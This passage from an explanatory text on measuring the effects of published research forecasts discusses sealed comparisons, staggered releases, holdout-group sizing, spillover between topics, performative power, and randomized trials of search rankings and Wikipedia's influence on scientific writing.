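Sealing the forecasts stops the operators from revising or dropping those that turn out badly. Gracia's lists can be used to test how well the forecasts predict research, but not whether publishing them would change it, because no randomly chosen set of forecasts was published for comparison.

The comparison should separate topics forecast to rise from topics forecast to fall. Suppose publication makes rising topics grow by 12% instead of 10%, and falling topics shrink by 12% instead of 10%. With equal numbers of each, the average change is zero in both the published and the sealed half, even though the table affected every published topic.

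Show-or-hide trials measure the effect of publishing a forecast, but not the slope. In an earlier example, a topic took 12% with no forecast and 20% when the operators published 20%. That eight-point gap is consistent with a slope of 0.5, but also with a slope of zero, where readers join any topic in the table regardless of its number. If the operators published 30%, the topic would take 25% with a slope of 0.5 and 20% with a slope of zero. Operators can use a show-or-hide trial to decide whether to publish at all, but they need some variation in the published numbers to decide which number to publish.

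### Releasing the table in stages

Operators can also withhold the whole table from some fields for a while. With twenty fields, a staggered release might work like this:

1. Divide the fields at random into four groups of five.
2. Make forecasts for all twenty, but publish them in only one group.
3. Add another group at each later release until every field has the table.
4. After each release, compare changes in the fields that have the table with changes in those still waiting.

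Suppose topics that the tool rates as rising gain 1.0 percentage point in fields where the table is public and 0.7 points in fields where it isn't. The table's estimated effect is the difference, 0.3 points. If a new AI assistant reaches every field in the same year and raises both figures by about the same amount, the difference barely changes. A before-and-after comparison within the first five fields would have included the assistant's effect in the estimate of the table's effect.

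A staggered release is easier to defend than a permanent control group because every group eventually gets the table. Slow publication is again the difficulty. If papers take three years to appear and the operators release the table to a new group every year, the waiting fields will have it before anyone can see its effect on the first group. If the releases are three years apart instead, the last group waits nine years, and few companies would ask that of paying customers.

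### How large a holdout group should be

Operators keep a *holdout group* outside the tool's influence for as long as they need clean data. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) developed the idea for medical risk scores in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*. One of their examples is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, which lowers their risk. A model retrained on data from those women would underestimate the risk associated with their features. To avoid this, doctors would treat a random group without using the score, and the operators would train the next version on that group alone.

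Using women who got a score but no treatment wouldn't solve the problem, because doctors had reasons for not treating them. Similarly, topics that appeared in the table but attracted nobody don't fairly represent what happens without a table.

A larger holdout group makes the next model better, but more people go without its help. If N people are available and n of them are held out, the total cost is

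k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here k₁ is the average cost per person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost with a score trained on n people. If k₂(n) = c + a/n, the cost is lowest when

n = √(aN/(k₁ − c)).

The best size for the holdout group therefore grows with the square root of the population. A population four times as large needs a holdout group only twice as large.

For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated a best group size of 10,271 by one method (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438) and 13,313 by another. They had to use synthetic data made to resemble the real records. The expected number of pre-eclampsia cases was almost the same for both sizes (8,172 and 8,164). They advise erring on the large side, because harm can rise steeply when the group is too small.

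These sizes are only about 3% of the population, but a small population would need a higher percentage. If the square-root rule still held with the same costs, a population of 200 would need a holdout group of about 230, which is impossible. Topics have different costs from pregnancies, so this isn't a recommendation, but people running a tool with only 200 topics may have to hide a large fraction of them to learn much.

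Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that withholding a medical score looks ethically doubtful, but argue that giving it to everyone can be worse, because the score then becomes increasingly inaccurate. The ethical objection is weaker for research forecasts, because a student in a holdout group chooses a thesis topic as students always have, and nobody yet knows whether the table would have improved the choice. If the table proves useful, though, people may refuse to go without it, as METR found when developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

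A forecast can also influence the holdout group. Doctors who use a score may learn its patterns and apply them to patients who have no score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning whole groups of doctors to work either with or without the score. For the topic table, this could mean holding out entire universities. If a topic then made up 5% of papers from those universities and 6% elsewhere, the table might explain the difference. But researchers at the held-out universities would still meet the table's readers at conferences and apply to funders who use it.

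### When researchers leave one topic for another

Even a randomized comparison of topics can be misleading, because topics compete for the same people. In the earlier example, researchers took up 30 more of the listed research directions than of the unlisted ones, but because of the list they had taken up only 20 more listed directions, and 10 fewer unlisted ones, than they otherwise would have.

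The estimate would also mislead operators deciding whether to publish forecasts for every topic, because there would then be no hidden topics to draw people from. The methods for recovering M from logs have the same problem, because they assume that one topic's forecast doesn't draw people from other topics.

The solution is to randomize whole fields, publishing the full table for some and nothing for others. If researchers move only between topics within their field, publishing one field's table doesn't affect another field's results. The operators can then compare how closely topics follow their forecasts with and without publication, or test whether publication concentrates papers in fewer topics.

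This costs a great deal of precision. Twenty fields with 200 topics each contain 4,000 topics, but one budget cut or new instrument can affect many topics in the same field. If outcomes for two topics in a field have a correlation of ρ, and each field has m topics, the required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 200 topics per field and a correlation of just 0.05, the factor is about 11, so the 4,000 topics provide about as much information as 365 independent ones. Adding more topics per field would help very little. Randomizing fields doesn't stop chemists from moving into biology, or a funder who covers both fields from shifting money between them.

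Operators can measure the spillover by publishing half the forecasts in some fields and none in others. The fields with no published forecasts show how many directions researchers would have taken up if nobody had seen a forecast, which a trial within one field can't show.

### Measuring performative power

The slope describes how outcomes respond to a forecast. Performative power describes how much the operator could change people's behaviour overall. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as

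P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where the sum runs over every participant u in the population U. F is the set of actions open to the operator, such as the tables it could publish. z(u) is what u does under the current action, z_f(u) is what u would do under action f, and dist measures the distance between them. "Sup" means the largest value that any action in F could produce or approach.

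P is the largest possible effect, so the effect of any single action is a lower bound on P. Suppose the participants are topics, z is a topic's share, and F contains every table within two percentage points of the honest one. If the slope is 0.5 throughout this range, the shifting experiment moves each share by 0.01 from what the honest table would have produced, so P is at least 0.01. The definition averages the sizes of the changes regardless of direction, so a topic that readers avoid counts as much as one they join. In an ordinary experiment, opposite reactions partly cancel, which is another reason to treat its result as a minimum.

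The operators don't need to know why people respond or how many rival tools exist, because the measured behaviour already includes those influences. Hardt and colleagues stress that power isn't the same as harm. A table that moves many researchers to better topics has just as much power as one that moves them to worse ones.

The best working model for these experiments comes from online search. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) reports an experiment in which a browser extension rearranged search results without the search company's cooperation. Each time a participant searched, the extension hid the page, chose an arrangement at random and displayed it, which took about 40 milliseconds. If the participant repeated a search, the extension kept the same arrangement so that nobody could see the results switch places.

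Over five months, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, almost all of them on Google. When the extension moved the first result down one place, its share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. Whichever result was on top got the most clicks on average, so a search engine that learned only from clicks could find evidence for several different orders. But Google's original first result got more clicks in the top position than other results did in that position. The experiment therefore separated the effect of position from some sign of real relevance, and a trial of a research-forecasting tool would need to do the same.

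Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assumed that rearranging one search didn't affect how people behaved in later ones. To make this plausible, they kept the changes small, and early users gave no sign of noticing them. Larger changes are risky; an earlier Bing experiment in the European Commission's investigation of Google ended after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse. The 85 participants in Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' study were people the researchers had contacted personally, so they may not represent search users in general.

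An extension could similarly reorder the topics or papers that a scholarly website recommends. It would record clicks within seconds, but a click need not lead to a new research project. In the trial described earlier, making journal articles free raised downloads but not citations, so a reordering that greatly changes clicks might still have little effect on research.

### Trials on what scientists write

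None of the studies of research-forecasting tools described so far randomized which forecasts scientists saw and then tracked what those scientists published. Such a trial may exist elsewhere, perhaps inside a company that sells lists of research topics.

Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, came fairly close to measuring a forecast's effect with a randomized trial of Wikipedia's influence on scientific writing. They found that adding ideas to Wikipedia led scientists to use those ideas more in the literature. According to a summary by MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, the average new article got 4,400 views a month and clearly influenced chemists' writing. This is good evidence that a public source can change scientific papers and that researchers can detect the change with a randomized trial. But an encyclopedia article explains existing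 knowledge rather than forecasting research. A chemist can also borrow its wording or ideas for a paper already under way, which takes much less commitment than starting on a new topic.

A trial on topic choice would need a fairly popular tool. Suppose 10% of a field's researchers use one, a fifth of those users choose a new topic in a given year, and the tool's list changes 5% of their choices. The tool would then redirect 0.1% of the field that year, or ten researchers out of 10,000. Ten people spread over two hundred topics would be too few to detect by counting papers.

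Following individual users would be much more sensitive. The operators could show each user a random half of the suggestions that suit them, seal the other half, and later check which topics the user took up. As a rough guide, suppose 15% of users who saw a set of suggestions chose a topic from it, compared with 10% of those who hadn't seen it. The operators would need about 700 users choosing topics in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A tool with 7,000 users could supply both groups in a year, but the operators would then have to wait two or three more years for the papers.
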